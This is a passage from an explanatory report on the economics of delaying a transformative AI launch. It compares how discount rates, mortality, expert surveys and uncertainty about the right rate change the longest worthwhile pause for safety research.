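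A slowdown alone makes matters worse in Gan's model. It helps only if safety researchers use the time, because what they learn makes every later AI model less dangerous. Without that knowledge, the final AI model in Gan's scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the proposed ceiling allows. Even if all computing power went to safety, researchers would need at least 17 months to close that gap.

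Trammell and Aschenbrenner study technology as a whole. If progress stopped at a level where some danger remained, a catastrophe would certainly happen eventually. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level. In their example, a sudden ten-year jump in progress raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent.

Growth also helps in their model because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Survival is possible only if η is above 1, which makes extra consumption lose value quickly enough for safety to become the better use of money. Halving the planner's discount rate has roughly the same effect on safety policy as doubling the level of technology. An impatient government therefore tolerates a higher hazard as well as giving the future less weight.

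Developing new technologies may also be dangerous, apart from the danger of living with them afterwards. If each technology carries a fixed risk, developing them sooner brings the risk forward without changing the total. If haste makes development riskier, some intermediate speed is safest. Suppose people must develop a set of technologies while other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Developing the technologies over ten years carries a risk of 2 percent, and taking twice as long halves that risk.

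| Years taken | Risk from development | Risk from other dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 5% | 5.4% |

In this example, the safest course takes 14 years, or four and a half if other dangers are ten times as large. In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A society growing more slowly than that, such as one that took 50 years in the example, would become both richer and safer by speeding up.

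This is a strong argument against stopping all technology permanently, but a much weaker one against delaying AI. The safest growth rate could be above zero but lower than the present one. Delaying AI also need not slow vaccines or other protective technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up some technologies while holding back others may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all technology.

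At Stern's hazard rate, even a ten-year halt to all progress would reduce humanity's chance of survival by only about 1 percent, while ten years of safety research would cut launch risk from 20 percent to 7 percent if that risk fell by a tenth each year.

### If medicine improves before the launch

Narrower AI tools or ordinary medical research may also lower mortality during the wait. Bostrom examines an extreme case in his model with a burst of safety progress, where mortality drops from 1/40 a year to 1/1,400 on the day the system is ready. He otherwise expects that rate only after a successful launch. Life after the launch is still twice as good as before.

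The table shows the best pause length, in years, for a system that is ready today, if the remaining risk falls by 5 percent each year after the initial burst. Bostrom gives no results for a ρ of 1.5 percent with unchanged mortality, so the column for that case is calculated from his model.

| Launch risk | Mortality 1/40, ρ = 3% | Mortality 1/40, ρ = 1.5% | Mortality 1/1,400, ρ = 3% | Mortality 1/1,400, ρ = 1.5% |
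|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 14.9 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 18.0 | 33.8 |

Halving ρ hardly changes the best pause while mortality is high, but lengthens it much more once mortality is low. When people no longer expect to die soon, their main loss from waiting is that better years arrive later, and how much they mind that depends on ρ. Halving ρ from 3 to 1.5 percent lowers the sum of ρ and mortality from 5.5 to 4 percent a year if annual mortality is 1/40, and from 3.1 to 1.6 percent if it is 1/1,400.

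Bostrom's starting rate of 1/40 is too high, so a medical breakthrough would have a smaller effect than the table suggests. The error makes no difference at a launch risk of 20 percent and a ρ of 3 percent, because the best pause is 1.3 years in both columns for that ρ. At higher risks, the present death rate already justifies pauses between the values in those two columns.

Even before mortality drops, people could plan a 50-year delay if they became confident that ageing-related deaths would fall by 90 percent within five years. Over those 50 years, they would face about as much risk of death as in ten years at current rates. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in mortality around the time the system is ready is more likely to be a rise, because less advanced AI could spread the means to make bioweapons or help to start a major war. If mortality doubled to 1/20, the best pause at a ρ of 3 percent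 would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months for a launch risk of 20 percent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 for a risk of 80 percent. He gives no probability for either change, so a planner can use these figures to see how sensitive the best pause is to mortality, but not to decide how far to adjust it today.

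## What ordinary policy discount rates say about waiting

An official assessing a delay to AI would probably take the discount rate from a government manual instead of choosing a value for ρ. In the United States and Britain, the standard rates now range from 3 to 7 percent a year after inflation. Economists designed them to assess roads, hospitals and pollution rules.

### How the two governments set their rates

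American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, agencies should calculate these once with a discount rate of 3 percent and again with 7 percent. The 3 percent rate reflects how people trade present consumption against later consumption, and the 7 percent rate reflects what private investment earns.

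The Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent in November 2023. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) starts with the return on ten-year government bonds, which had averaged 1.7 percent above consumer price inflation over the previous 30 years, and adds 0.3 points to switch to a different measure of inflation.

The lower rate did not last. President Trump told the budget office to bring back the 2003 version of Circular A-4, in an executive order quoted by the environmental data group EDGI in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, the office's director also restored the 1992 rules for federal spending programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). An American agency that proposed a rule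 to delay AI would therefore have to report its results at both 3 and 7 percent.

Britain starts from the Ramsey rule instead of market returns. For more than 20 years the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for assessing public projects, used a rate of 3.5 percent:

0.5 (ρ) + 1 × 2 (ηg) + 1 (catastrophe allowance) = 3.5 percent

HM Treasury's discount rate included a term, L, to allow for unpredictable risks that project assessments normally leave out. For health, the Treasury used a separate rate of 1.5 percent, which omits the growth term.

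In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a discount rate of 3 percent. They lowered expected growth to 1.5 percent, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of rare economic disasters. This gave 1.875 percent, which they rounded up to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, survey answers and foreign practice. They then added one percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well, which makes their benefits less valuable.

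The government cut the headline rate to 3 percent in its autumn Budget, a change dated 28 October 2026 in the update history of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They also promised to review the rate every five years.

### A delay that halves a 10 percent risk

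Suppose a launch today has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a delay would cut that to 5 percent. Life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now (k = 2), and the annual discount rate on all welfare is r. A year of present-day life counts as one unit, so an endless future at today's standard is worth 1/r.

Launching now has an expected value of

0.90 · 2/r = 1.8/r

Waiting T years gives T ordinary years followed by a safer launch:

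[1 − e^(−rT)]/r + e^(−rT) · 0.95 · 2/r = [1 + 0.9 · e^(−rT)]/r

The two are equal when e^(−rT) is 8/9, so the longest worthwhile delay is

T = ln(9/8)/r = 0.118/r

The last column of the table shows how quickly launch risk would have to fall each year to halve within that time.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Longest worthwhile delay | Yearly fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US, return on private investment | 1.7 years | 34% |
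| 3.5% | UK until October 2026 | 3.4 years | 19% |
| 3% | US, consumption; UK since October 2026 | 3.9 years | 16% |
| 2% | US, 2023 version | 5.9 years | 11% |
| 1.5% | UK health rate before the 2026 revision | 7.9 years | 8% |
| 0.1% | Stern's extinction hazard alone | 118 years | 0.6% |

Even at a 7 percent discount rate, a delay of a year and a half is worthwhile if it halves the risk. On the same assumption, Amodei's proposal for an extra year or two of alignment work would be worthwhile at 3 percent, and at 7 percent if it took no more than about 20 months.

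A ten-year delay is harder to justify. At a 3 percent discount rate, it would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole 10 percent risk, because removing that risk justifies a delay of at most 7.4 years. A ten-year delay would break even if it cut the risk from 25 percent to 16 percent. People who agree about discounting may therefore disagree about a ten-year slowdown because they estimate the danger differently.

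These are the longest delays that break even, and the best delay is shorter. If launch risk falls by a tenth each year, it takes 6.6 years to halve, which is too long to wait at a discount rate of 2 percent. The best delay at that rate is about two years. At 3 percent or more, it is best to launch at once.

The figure of 0.118 also depends on k. If life after the launch were vastly better, the figure would fall to 0.054, and the longest delay at 3 percent would be 1.8 years. If AI only made people richer and η were 2, k could be at most 7/6. At that value, the figure would be 0.77, and the longest delay at 3 percent would be almost 26 years. This changes the longest delay more than switching from a 7 percent rate to a 2 percent rate does.

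The case isolates the effect of the discount rate by leaving out several other things that matter. It treats welfare as a steady stream, so nobody dies during the wait and nobody lives longer after the launch. It also assumes that ordinary economic growth does not improve life before the launch, that no other disaster threatens humanity, and that the delay is certain to reduce risk by the specified amount.

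### Parts of the rate that do not belong

An official who applied the old British rate to this case would mistakenly discount welfare for growth. The rate's 2 percentage points for ηg are meant for discounting money, and k already measures how good life is.

The other option is to keep the catastrophe allowance, L. This would count some dangers twice, because the case already includes launch risk and a fuller model would add a hazard rate. Freeman and Groom point out that the old guidance never broke L down into human extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete. If all of it were for extinction, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving the next century.

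The table removes these parts from the old 3.5 percent.

| Parts of the old UK rate | Discount rate | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3.5% | 3.4 years |
| Without the catastrophe allowance | 2.5% | 4.7 years |
| Without the growth term | 1.5% | 7.9 years |
| Pure time preference alone | 0.5% | 24 years |
| Pure time preference and Stern's hazard | 0.6% | 20 years |

An analyst who keeps the Treasury's pure time preference and adds Stern's hazard once would accept a delay almost six times as long as the headline rate implies. The Treasury's pure time preference is also a choice, and for very long projects the Green Book used to call for a second calculation with ρ set to zero. That would leave only the hazard and allow a delay of 118 years.

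The new British rate of 3 percent also needs care when applied to health. Freeman and Groom want to abolish the separate health rate so that every department discounts in the same way. Departments would first convert health into money, let its value per unit rise over time, and then apply the standard rate. They say that a rise of about 2 percent a year would be an acceptable default until better evidence is available. An official who followed this method would in effect discount health at about 1 percent and accept a delay of almost 12 years, compared with 3.9 years if the official left out the rising value.

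Not all health economists are happy with treating health as money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes observes that people cannot save or bank health, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later in life. If that is right, the fact that people in markets prefer money sooner is weak evidence that they prefer health sooner.

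America's 7 percent rate has a different flaw. It measures the return on private investment, which matters if a delay leaves data centres idle or diverts money from productive companies. But an analyst can count that loss as a cost of waiting without discounting everyone's later welfare at 7 percent. According to *Circular A-4* (2025), an article in the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy*, the 2023 circular did this by replacing the 7 percent rate with a shadow price of capital, meaning the value of the consumption that a dollar of investment would eventually provide.

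For example, a dollar invested at 7 percent forever pays 7 cents a year. At a consumption discount rate of 2 percent, those payments are worth $3.50, so the analyst would multiply the lost investment by 3.5. This is an extreme case because few investments last forever. Even a large multiplier raises the cost of waiting only once, whereas discounting at 7 percent also cuts the value of survival fifty years from now by about 97 percent.

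The British review itself advises against using a standard rate for decisions of this size. Freeman and Groom recommend a full welfare analysis for transformational projects, which "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself", and for any effects more than about 125 years away. Over such long periods, small errors in a discount rate compound into huge ones.

They would also allow a lower rate of 1.5 percent for what they call social insurance, meaning projects such as pandemic preparedness that pay off when society is in deep trouble. Delaying AI seems to qualify, and the lower rate would roughly double the longest delay, from 3.9 to 7.9 years. But the argument for that rate doesn't quite apply to extinction, because it rests on money being worth more to people who have become poor, and extinction leaves nobody to receive the money. An analyst who measures welfare and includes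 launch risk directly in the calculation needs neither the reduction for insurance nor the extra percentage point for ordinary projects.

### Centuries of added life

The corrections so far all lengthen the acceptable delay. But high official rates can understate the harm of waiting if the main benefit of AI is a much longer life.

Suppose AI cuts the yearly death rate from the current 0.8 percent to Bostrom's 1/1,400, and the analyst counts only people alive today. The delay still cuts the launch risk from 10 percent to 5 percent. The table gives the longest worthwhile delay in years. The calculation accounts for people's chance of dying and also applies the discount rate to their years of life.

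| Discount rate | Original case | Longer lives, twice as good | Longer lives, no better than now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 118 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 1.5% | 7.9 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 2% | 5.9 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| 3% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 11.4 |
| 7% | 1.7 | 1.4 | no limit |

In the last column, a higher rate favours waiting. At 7 percent, a life that would last 1,400 years on average is worth only 14 years after discounting, and an ordinary life is worth almost 13. An AI that abolished most death would then not be worth a 10 percent risk, and any delay would be better than launching today. Few people would agree that 1,300 more years of life are worth about one extra year. For someone who expects AI to improve health more than wealth, the 7 percent rate therefore greatly understates the loss from waiting.

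The original case has a separate problem. A society that discounts at 0.1 percent a year accepts a delay of 118 years only if new generations fully make up for the people who die during the wait. Counting those deaths as losses shortens the acceptable delay to about seven years. At a rate this low, the choice between counting existing people and counting all generations matters far more than any correction to the discount rate.

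If life after the launch is both longer and twice as good, the official rates give a maximum delay of one and a half to two and a half years. Correcting the rates for growth and hazard leaves about 0.5 percent, which raises the maximum only to about five years. The two kinds of error partly cancel here by coincidence, but they do not in the other columns.

### Market interest rates and AI

AI makes bond yields an unreliable basis for a discount rate. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction should push interest rates up. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, so borrowers have to offer more to attract savings.

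A rise in the interest rate therefore cannot show which of the two futures investors expect. Suppose the market rate starts at 2 percent, with half a point from pure time preference and the rest from expected growth of 1.5 percent with an η of 1. If investors come to expect growth of 10 percent, the rate rises to 10.5 percent. If they come to expect a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 4 percent. For a government that used the market rate as its discount rate, the longest delay in the 10-to-5-percent case would fall from 5.9 years to 13 months if investors expected the faster growth, or to 2.9 years if they expected the extinction risk.

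When investors become more afraid of the danger that a delay would reduce, the discount rate rises, and the official calculation perversely supports a shorter delay. An analyst can avoid this by removing that fear from the discount rate and counting it as launch risk instead, but bond prices don't show how much of the rate comes from fear.

British bond yields in June 2026 suggest that investors as a group did not expect growth of 10 percent or a high risk of extinction in the near future. Freeman and Groom report yields after inflation of 1.7 percent on ten-year bonds and 2 percent on forty-year ones, close to what ordinary growth would produce. Investors may be wrong, and yields also move for other reasons. Freeman and Groom attribute the gap that had opened in earlier years between yields and the Green Book rate partly to central-bank bond purchases.

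An official rate based on the Ramsey rule would also rise if AI raised growth forecasts. Freeman and Groom recommend an early review whenever those forecasts change substantially. If forecasters expected growth of 10 percent, Freeman and Groom's formula would give a standard rate of 13.5 percent, and the longest delay would shrink to ten months. The US rates of 3 and 7 percent would not change, because they are fixed numbers from 2003. The 2 percent rate would have changed slowly, since it averaged 30 years of yields and was due for an update only every three years, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

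Disasters can raise or lower interest rates. Freeman and Groom subtract half a point for wars, depressions and other shocks that leave survivors poorer, because people save more when they fear hard times. The risk that everyone dies gives people no such reason to save, since nobody would be left to use the savings. An allowance for catastrophe therefore added a point to the old British rate but takes half a point off the new one. Whether the risk of an AI catastrophe should raise or lower the rate depends on whether anyone would survive it.

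### Short horizons

Many decisions about AI involve no stated discount rate. A company may look only two years ahead, and a politician only as far as the next election. Ignoring everything after a cut-off has much the same effect as using a high discount rate.

If the decision-maker counts only the next H years, and gives each of them full weight, launching now in the 10-to-5-percent case is worth 1.8H ordinary years. Waiting T years is worth T + 1.9(H − T). The longest worthwhile delay is then

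T = H/9

Someone who looks two years ahead would wait less than three months, and someone who looks five years ahead would wait almost seven months. Someone who looks 35 years ahead would wait 3.9 years, the same as someone who discounts at 3 percent. A discount rate of 7 percent corresponds to a horizon of only 15 years.

In Gan's more detailed example, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger models. The scenario begins when AI has fully automated software engineering. At full speed, the company then needs 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, and the AI Futures Project's judgments imply a 75 percent risk of losing control in the process.

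In one of Gan's policies, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the normal development path up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, each step of the original research takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest can go to safety research.

The policy cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and all of the value over two years.

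Both percentages describe the same policy, under which customers get nothing for the first two years. Gan assumes that the value of AI services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, so it doubles each year even if the models do not improve. Under that assumption, the first two years provide less than a tenth of the five-year total.

Gan reports lost services and the risk of catastrophe separately. A rough way to combine them is to assume that a loss of control would end all services to customers. Over five years, the safety-first policy then delivers about 80 percent of the services that a risk-free company at full speed would provide. Racing ahead delivers at most about 30 percent, because services stop within 18 months in three cases out of four. A purely self-interested customer should therefore prefer the slow company over five years. Over two years, with the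 same estimate of the danger, that customer should prefer the fast one, because the slow company provides no services in that time.

Better evidence about safety research would reduce the services lost under the policy. If research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, the version that gives up the least needs only seven and a half months of pure safety work at the start and loses 4.1 percent of five-year services. Given those inputs, the 13 percent should not be read as an estimate of what a real slowdown would give up. The horizon matters because services grow quickly, as they would under most forecasts of transformative AI, so its importance does not depend on the exact figures.

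### How much safety the ordinary rules already support

Governments could spend far more on AI safety than they do now without changing their discount rates or giving weight to future generations. Jones argues this using the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. At the American figure of $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over the next two decades, it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on prevention.

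The discount rate hardly affects this result, because the spending and the danger fall in the same 20 years. If all the danger came at the end of that period, the justified spending would drop to about 3.6 percent of GDP at a 3 percent discount rate and 2.3 percent at a 7 percent rate. All these figures assume that the money removes the risk entirely, but nobody knows how far spending can reduce it. Jones therefore builds a model in which the effectiveness of spending varies. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is still worthwhile, even if the welfare of later generations is given no weight.

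As a check, Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. That is around 13 percent of a year's GDP for each percentage point of risk, or roughly an eighth of what the official value of life would support. The comparison shows that governments accept large costs to prevent deaths. It is weaker evidence for spending a full year's GDP to reduce the risk by one percentage point, although the country might have been willing to pay more than it did.

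The value of a statistical life is also least reliable for large risks, because it comes from choices about small ones, such as how much extra pay people want for slightly riskier jobs. If delay cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, it would be worth $500,000 per person by this measure, several times what most people earn in a year. A person can be willing to pay $100 to avoid a risk of one in 100,000 but be unable to pay $500,000 to avoid a 5 percent risk.

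Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for pandemics. Together, these imply a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American then has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

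If a life is valued at $10 million, a programme that removed a tenth of that danger would be worth $10,000 per American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. If the deaths would otherwise fall evenly over the decade, discounting reduces this to $2.9 trillion at 3 percent and $2.4 trillion at 7 percent. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent lowers the programme's value by only a sixth, but it cuts the longest worthwhile delay in the original case by more than half. Official rates therefore do little to weaken the argument for safety spending that produces results in the next few years. They matter much more for a delay, because it gives up benefits that would last for centuries.

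The AI estimate is probably the weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's calculation. Ord's 10 percent combines a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20 percent risk if it does. Spreading that over a century puts only about 1 percent in the next decade. Anyone who accepts Ord's 20 percent but expects transformative AI within ten years would need a figure many times larger. Shulman and Thornley say that AI risk may not be constant, though they give reasons to think this decade could be safer than later ones.

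Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis to arguments about the far future, partly because voters would reject the extreme sacrifices those arguments imply. They think a policy based on the interests of people alive today would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the far future. This is more convincing for vaccines and laboratory safety, which mainly cost money, than for a long delay to AI. If AI would save lives, some people alive today would die because of the delay. At the British discount rate of 3 percent, people alive today should accept a delay of at most two and a half years to halve a 10 percent risk, if life after the launch would be longer and twice as good.

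## When the right rate is uncertain or falls over time

Official manuals give analysts one discount rate, but nobody knows the right rate for a future that may last centuries. Analysts should average the discount factors, or weights, that the plausible rates imply, rather than the rates themselves. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that averaging the rates badly undervalues distant benefits.

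### Averaging weights instead of rates

Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 percent, so the average rate is 2.55 percent. The table shows what a benefit of 1 is worth today under each method. The last column gives the yearly rate at which the average weight is falling by that date.

| Years ahead | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Weight at 2.55% | Implied rate by then |
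|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.779 | 0.887 | 0.880 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 0.970 | 0.223 | 0.597 | 0.465 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.007 | 0.456 | 0.078 | 0.14% |
| 200 | 0.819 | 0.00005 | 0.409 | 0.006 | 0.10% |

Five years ahead, the two methods differ by less than 1 percent. A century ahead, they differ almost sixfold. By then the 5 percent case adds almost nothing to the average weight, so the average falls at nearly the same pace as the weight in the 0.1 percent case. In general, if rate r_i has probability p_i, the implied rate at time t is

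R(t) = Σ p_i · r_i · e^(−r_i t) / Σ p_i · e^(−r_i t)

R(t) is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by the value it leaves at date t. High rates leave little value at distant dates, so R(t) falls towards the lowest possible rate as t increases.

The effect is largest for benefits that never end. A permanent benefit of 1 a year is worth 1,000 at a discount rate of 0.1 percent and 20 at 5 percent, which averages to 510. At the average rate of 2.55 percent, it is worth only 39.

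The result holds only if uncertainty about the rate lasts, because if the rate fluctuates around a known level, high and low years cancel out over a century. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to measure how much lasting uncertainty raises the value of distant benefits.

### What averaging does to a delay

Delaying a permanent benefit by a year loses one year of it, whichever discount rate is right. If the total benefit averages 510 years' worth, that is a loss of 0.2 percent. A one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival therefore justifies up to 5.1 years of delay, if survival is already likely and the years spent waiting are worth little. At a discount rate of 2.55 percent, the same gain would justify less than five months.

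The 0.1 percent case largely determines the result because it contains 98 percent of the total value. The size of its influence depends on its probability. The next table again uses the delay that cuts launch risk from 10 to 5 percent, with the original assumptions.

| Chance that the rate is 0.1% and not 5% | Share of total value in the 0.1% case | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 years |
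| 1% | 34% | 3.6 years |
| 10% | 85% | 19 years |
| 50% | 98% | 98 years |
| 100% | 100% | 118 years |

A 1 percent chance of the low rate adds little more than a year. The effective discount rate approaches the lowest possible rate in the very far future, but how much that lowest rate affects a decision about the next few years depends on its probability and on how low it is.

Averaging over discount rates does not always favour waiting, either. In Bostrom's case with a launch risk of 80 percent that falls by 1 percent a year and a k of 1, the best delay is 14.3 years with no discounting and 102.5 years at 5 percent. Someone who gives the two rates equal odds should wait about 15 years. Centuries of extra life are worth far more without discounting, so the zero rate again dominates the average, and here it favours an earlier launch.

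### Uncertain facts

When the uncertain part of the rate is the extinction hazard, averaging the weights is an ordinary expected-value calculation. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 percent a year, humanity has a 45.6 percent chance of surviving the next century, which is the average weight in the first table.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, work out what happens when the hazard could take any value in a continuous range. With a common bell-like or skewed distribution (the gamma), the average weight is

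G(t) = (1 + h·t/n)^(−n)

where h is the average hazard and n is larger when people are more certain of it. If h is 1 percent and n is 1, the discount rate starts at 1 percent and falls to 0.5 percent after a century. This curve is a hyperbola, the same shape that psychologists use to describe human impatience.

Uncertainty about growth is harder to handle. Weitzman considered it, imagining that a new technology might bring enormous progress or that people a century from now might feel crowded and disappointed. But his argument assumes that the project is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff is unrelated to how the future turns out. Transformative AI meets neither condition, so an analyst has to compare welfare with and without the delay in each scenario and then average the results.

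There is a further puzzle with money, which the economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004. A dollar invested for a century grows to $1.11 at 0.1 percent and $148 at 5 percent. The average is $75, which corresponds to a return of 4.3 percent a year, so the highest rate dominates when we average future values. Most economists in the later debate accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about the reasons. The puzzle does not arise for the hazard rate, because the quantity to average is the chance that people are still alive.

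### Disputed values

No future event will show whether the right rate of pure time preference (ρ) is 0.1 percent or 5 percent. A person can still assign probabilities to the moral views behind these rates, but adding up values across the views requires a common scale, and neither view supplies one.

The figure of 510 assumes that both views attach the same importance to a year of life today. If we assume instead that they attach the same importance to a year of life a century from now, the 5 percent view values the whole future at 2,686, compared with 1,000 for the 0.1 percent view. Changing only the date on which the two views are assumed to agree therefore makes the 5 percent view account for most of the value at stake.

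Most people find it natural to give value today the same weight under every view. The objection is that the view most concerned with the future then nearly always determines the decision, even if hardly anyone believes it. A 1 percent probability that the combined rate is a billionth a year would justify a delay of 100,000 years to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* reaches a more extreme result for climate change. If ρ has even an infinitesimal probability of being close to zero, the expected harm from warming can grow without limit.

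A defender can reply that a view should count for more when more is at stake on it. This is convincing for a factual question, since a low hazard would make a long future likely, but less so for a moral one, where people disagree partly about how much is at stake.

Several other methods limit the influence of the future-minded view. The table shows their results for an even split between combined rates of 0.1 and 5 percent. It assumes that launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that all generations count, and that life after the launch is so good that the years spent waiting hardly matter.

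| Method | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Follow the 0.1% view | 29 years |
| Follow the 5% view | none |
| Use the average rate, 2.55% | 3 months |
| Average the values, with a year today equally important on both views | 27 years |
| Average the values after equalising the stakes | 4 months |
| Bargain | about 8 years |

Equalising the stakes means rescaling each view so that the whole future has the same total value on both. This stops either view from outweighing the other merely because its numbers are larger. But it also gives equal weight to a view on which little is at stake and one on which the stakes are catastrophic, and other ways of equalising would give different answers.

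Bargaining treats the views as two parties who must agree on a date. The standard solution, due to John Nash, picks the date that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one party's values by ten leaves that date unchanged, so the views don't need a common scale. The solution does depend on what happens if talks fail. The figure of eight years in the table assumes a coin toss between the two preferred dates. If failure meant an immediate launch, the party with the 5 percent view would get its preferred date without a deal and would refuse any delay.

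Using the median rate is simpler still. In this example, a lower rate always means a longer preferred delay, so no majority would want to move away from the date the median rate implies. The median's weakness is that it ignores how strongly people care, but this also prevents a small group with extreme views from controlling it. Two equally likely views have no single median, but surveys of experts provide one.

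### What economists recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed economists who had published on social discounting in leading journals since 2000. In 2014 they contacted 627 potential experts, of whom 185 (30 percent) gave numbers. They asked each expert to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with effects across generations, and to recommend global averages for the next century and beyond.

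| | Mean | Median | Most common | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 10% |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 1.10% | 0.5% | 0 | 0 to 8% |
| Curvature of utility (η) | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth rate (g) | 1.70% | 1.6% | 2% | −2 to 5% |

The experts surveyed also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. More than three quarters would accept 2 percent, and 92 percent of them would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Weitzman's survey of more than 2,000 economists, published in 2001, found a mean of about 4 percent, a median of 3 percent and answers from −3 to 27 percent.

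The agreement on 2 percent is weaker evidence about AI than it appears. Drupp and colleagues asked experts for a rate to apply to money, after any adjustment for a project's own risk. The experts reached similar figures for different reasons, and most did not follow the Ramsey rule. When the researchers applied the rule to each expert's inputs, they got an average of 3.48 percent, more than a percentage point above what the experts recommended.

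The experts' answers on ρ, which apply to survival and years of life, are much further apart. About 38 percent of the experts chose a value between zero and 0.1 percent, while the mean was 1.1 percent. With Stern's extinction hazard of 0.1 percent added, a gain of one percentage point in the probability of survival justifies ten years of delay at the most common answer, 1.7 years at the median and ten months at the mean. In the example used to compare methods, the median implies a best delay of about 12 years.

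Averaging the experts' values instead of their rates would lengthen these delays. Even if everyone else refused to wait, the 38 percent of experts whose rates are at or near zero would bring the average delay for one percentage point to between 1.9 and 3.8 years. Deciding whether to give those experts that much influence raises the problem of the common scale again.

Newer surveys have produced broadly similar results. Philosophers who work on discounting, when asked the same questions, also centred on 2 percent. Freeman and Groom's survey for their 2026 review of the British rate found answers consistent with 2 percent before any allowance for project risk. Their respondents strongly favoured rates that decline over longer horizons, and many expected consumption growth to slow from 1.5 to 1 percent a year over the next century.

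### How a falling rate can reverse a plan

People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain this. He suggests that an AI launch could be delayed in the same way, with those in charge thinking "not today" on the planned date and again on every later date.

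A numerical example shows how strong the bias has to be. Suppose launch risk stays at 20 percent, a successful launch makes life longer but no better, and people discount at 3 percent a year. With Bostrom's death rates, launching today instead of next year loses 0.19 of the coming year, because everyone may die, and gains 0.61 of a year later on, because fewer people die before the launch. The gain is larger than the loss, so a consistent planner launches today.

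Now suppose the planner also cuts the weight of everything beyond the coming year to a quarter. The later gain shrinks to 0.15, less than the loss of 0.19, so the planner waits. Launching next year still looks better than launching the year after, because both the loss and the gain then lie beyond the coming year and shrink by the same factor. So the planner intends to launch next year, but waits again when next year comes. Measured at a steady 3 percent discount rate, never launching loses 30 percent of the expected value. If the planner only halved the weight of later years, the gain would be 0.30 and the launch would go ahead, so endless delay requires a severe bias or a launch that is barely worthwhile.

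The same bias can also cause haste if life after the launch is twice as good. Launching would improve the coming year on average, so a planner who had intended to wait for more safety research might abandon the pause.

Bostrom describes another way a pause could become endless, even if no individual is inconsistent. If the people who control the launch are always healthy and not very old, waiting a few decades suits them, and by then a new group with the same reasons to wait has replaced them. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A joint American and Chinese delay of the kind the AI Futures Project recommends would be closer to an international body, which is a reason to agree in advance on the level of launch risk that would end the delay.

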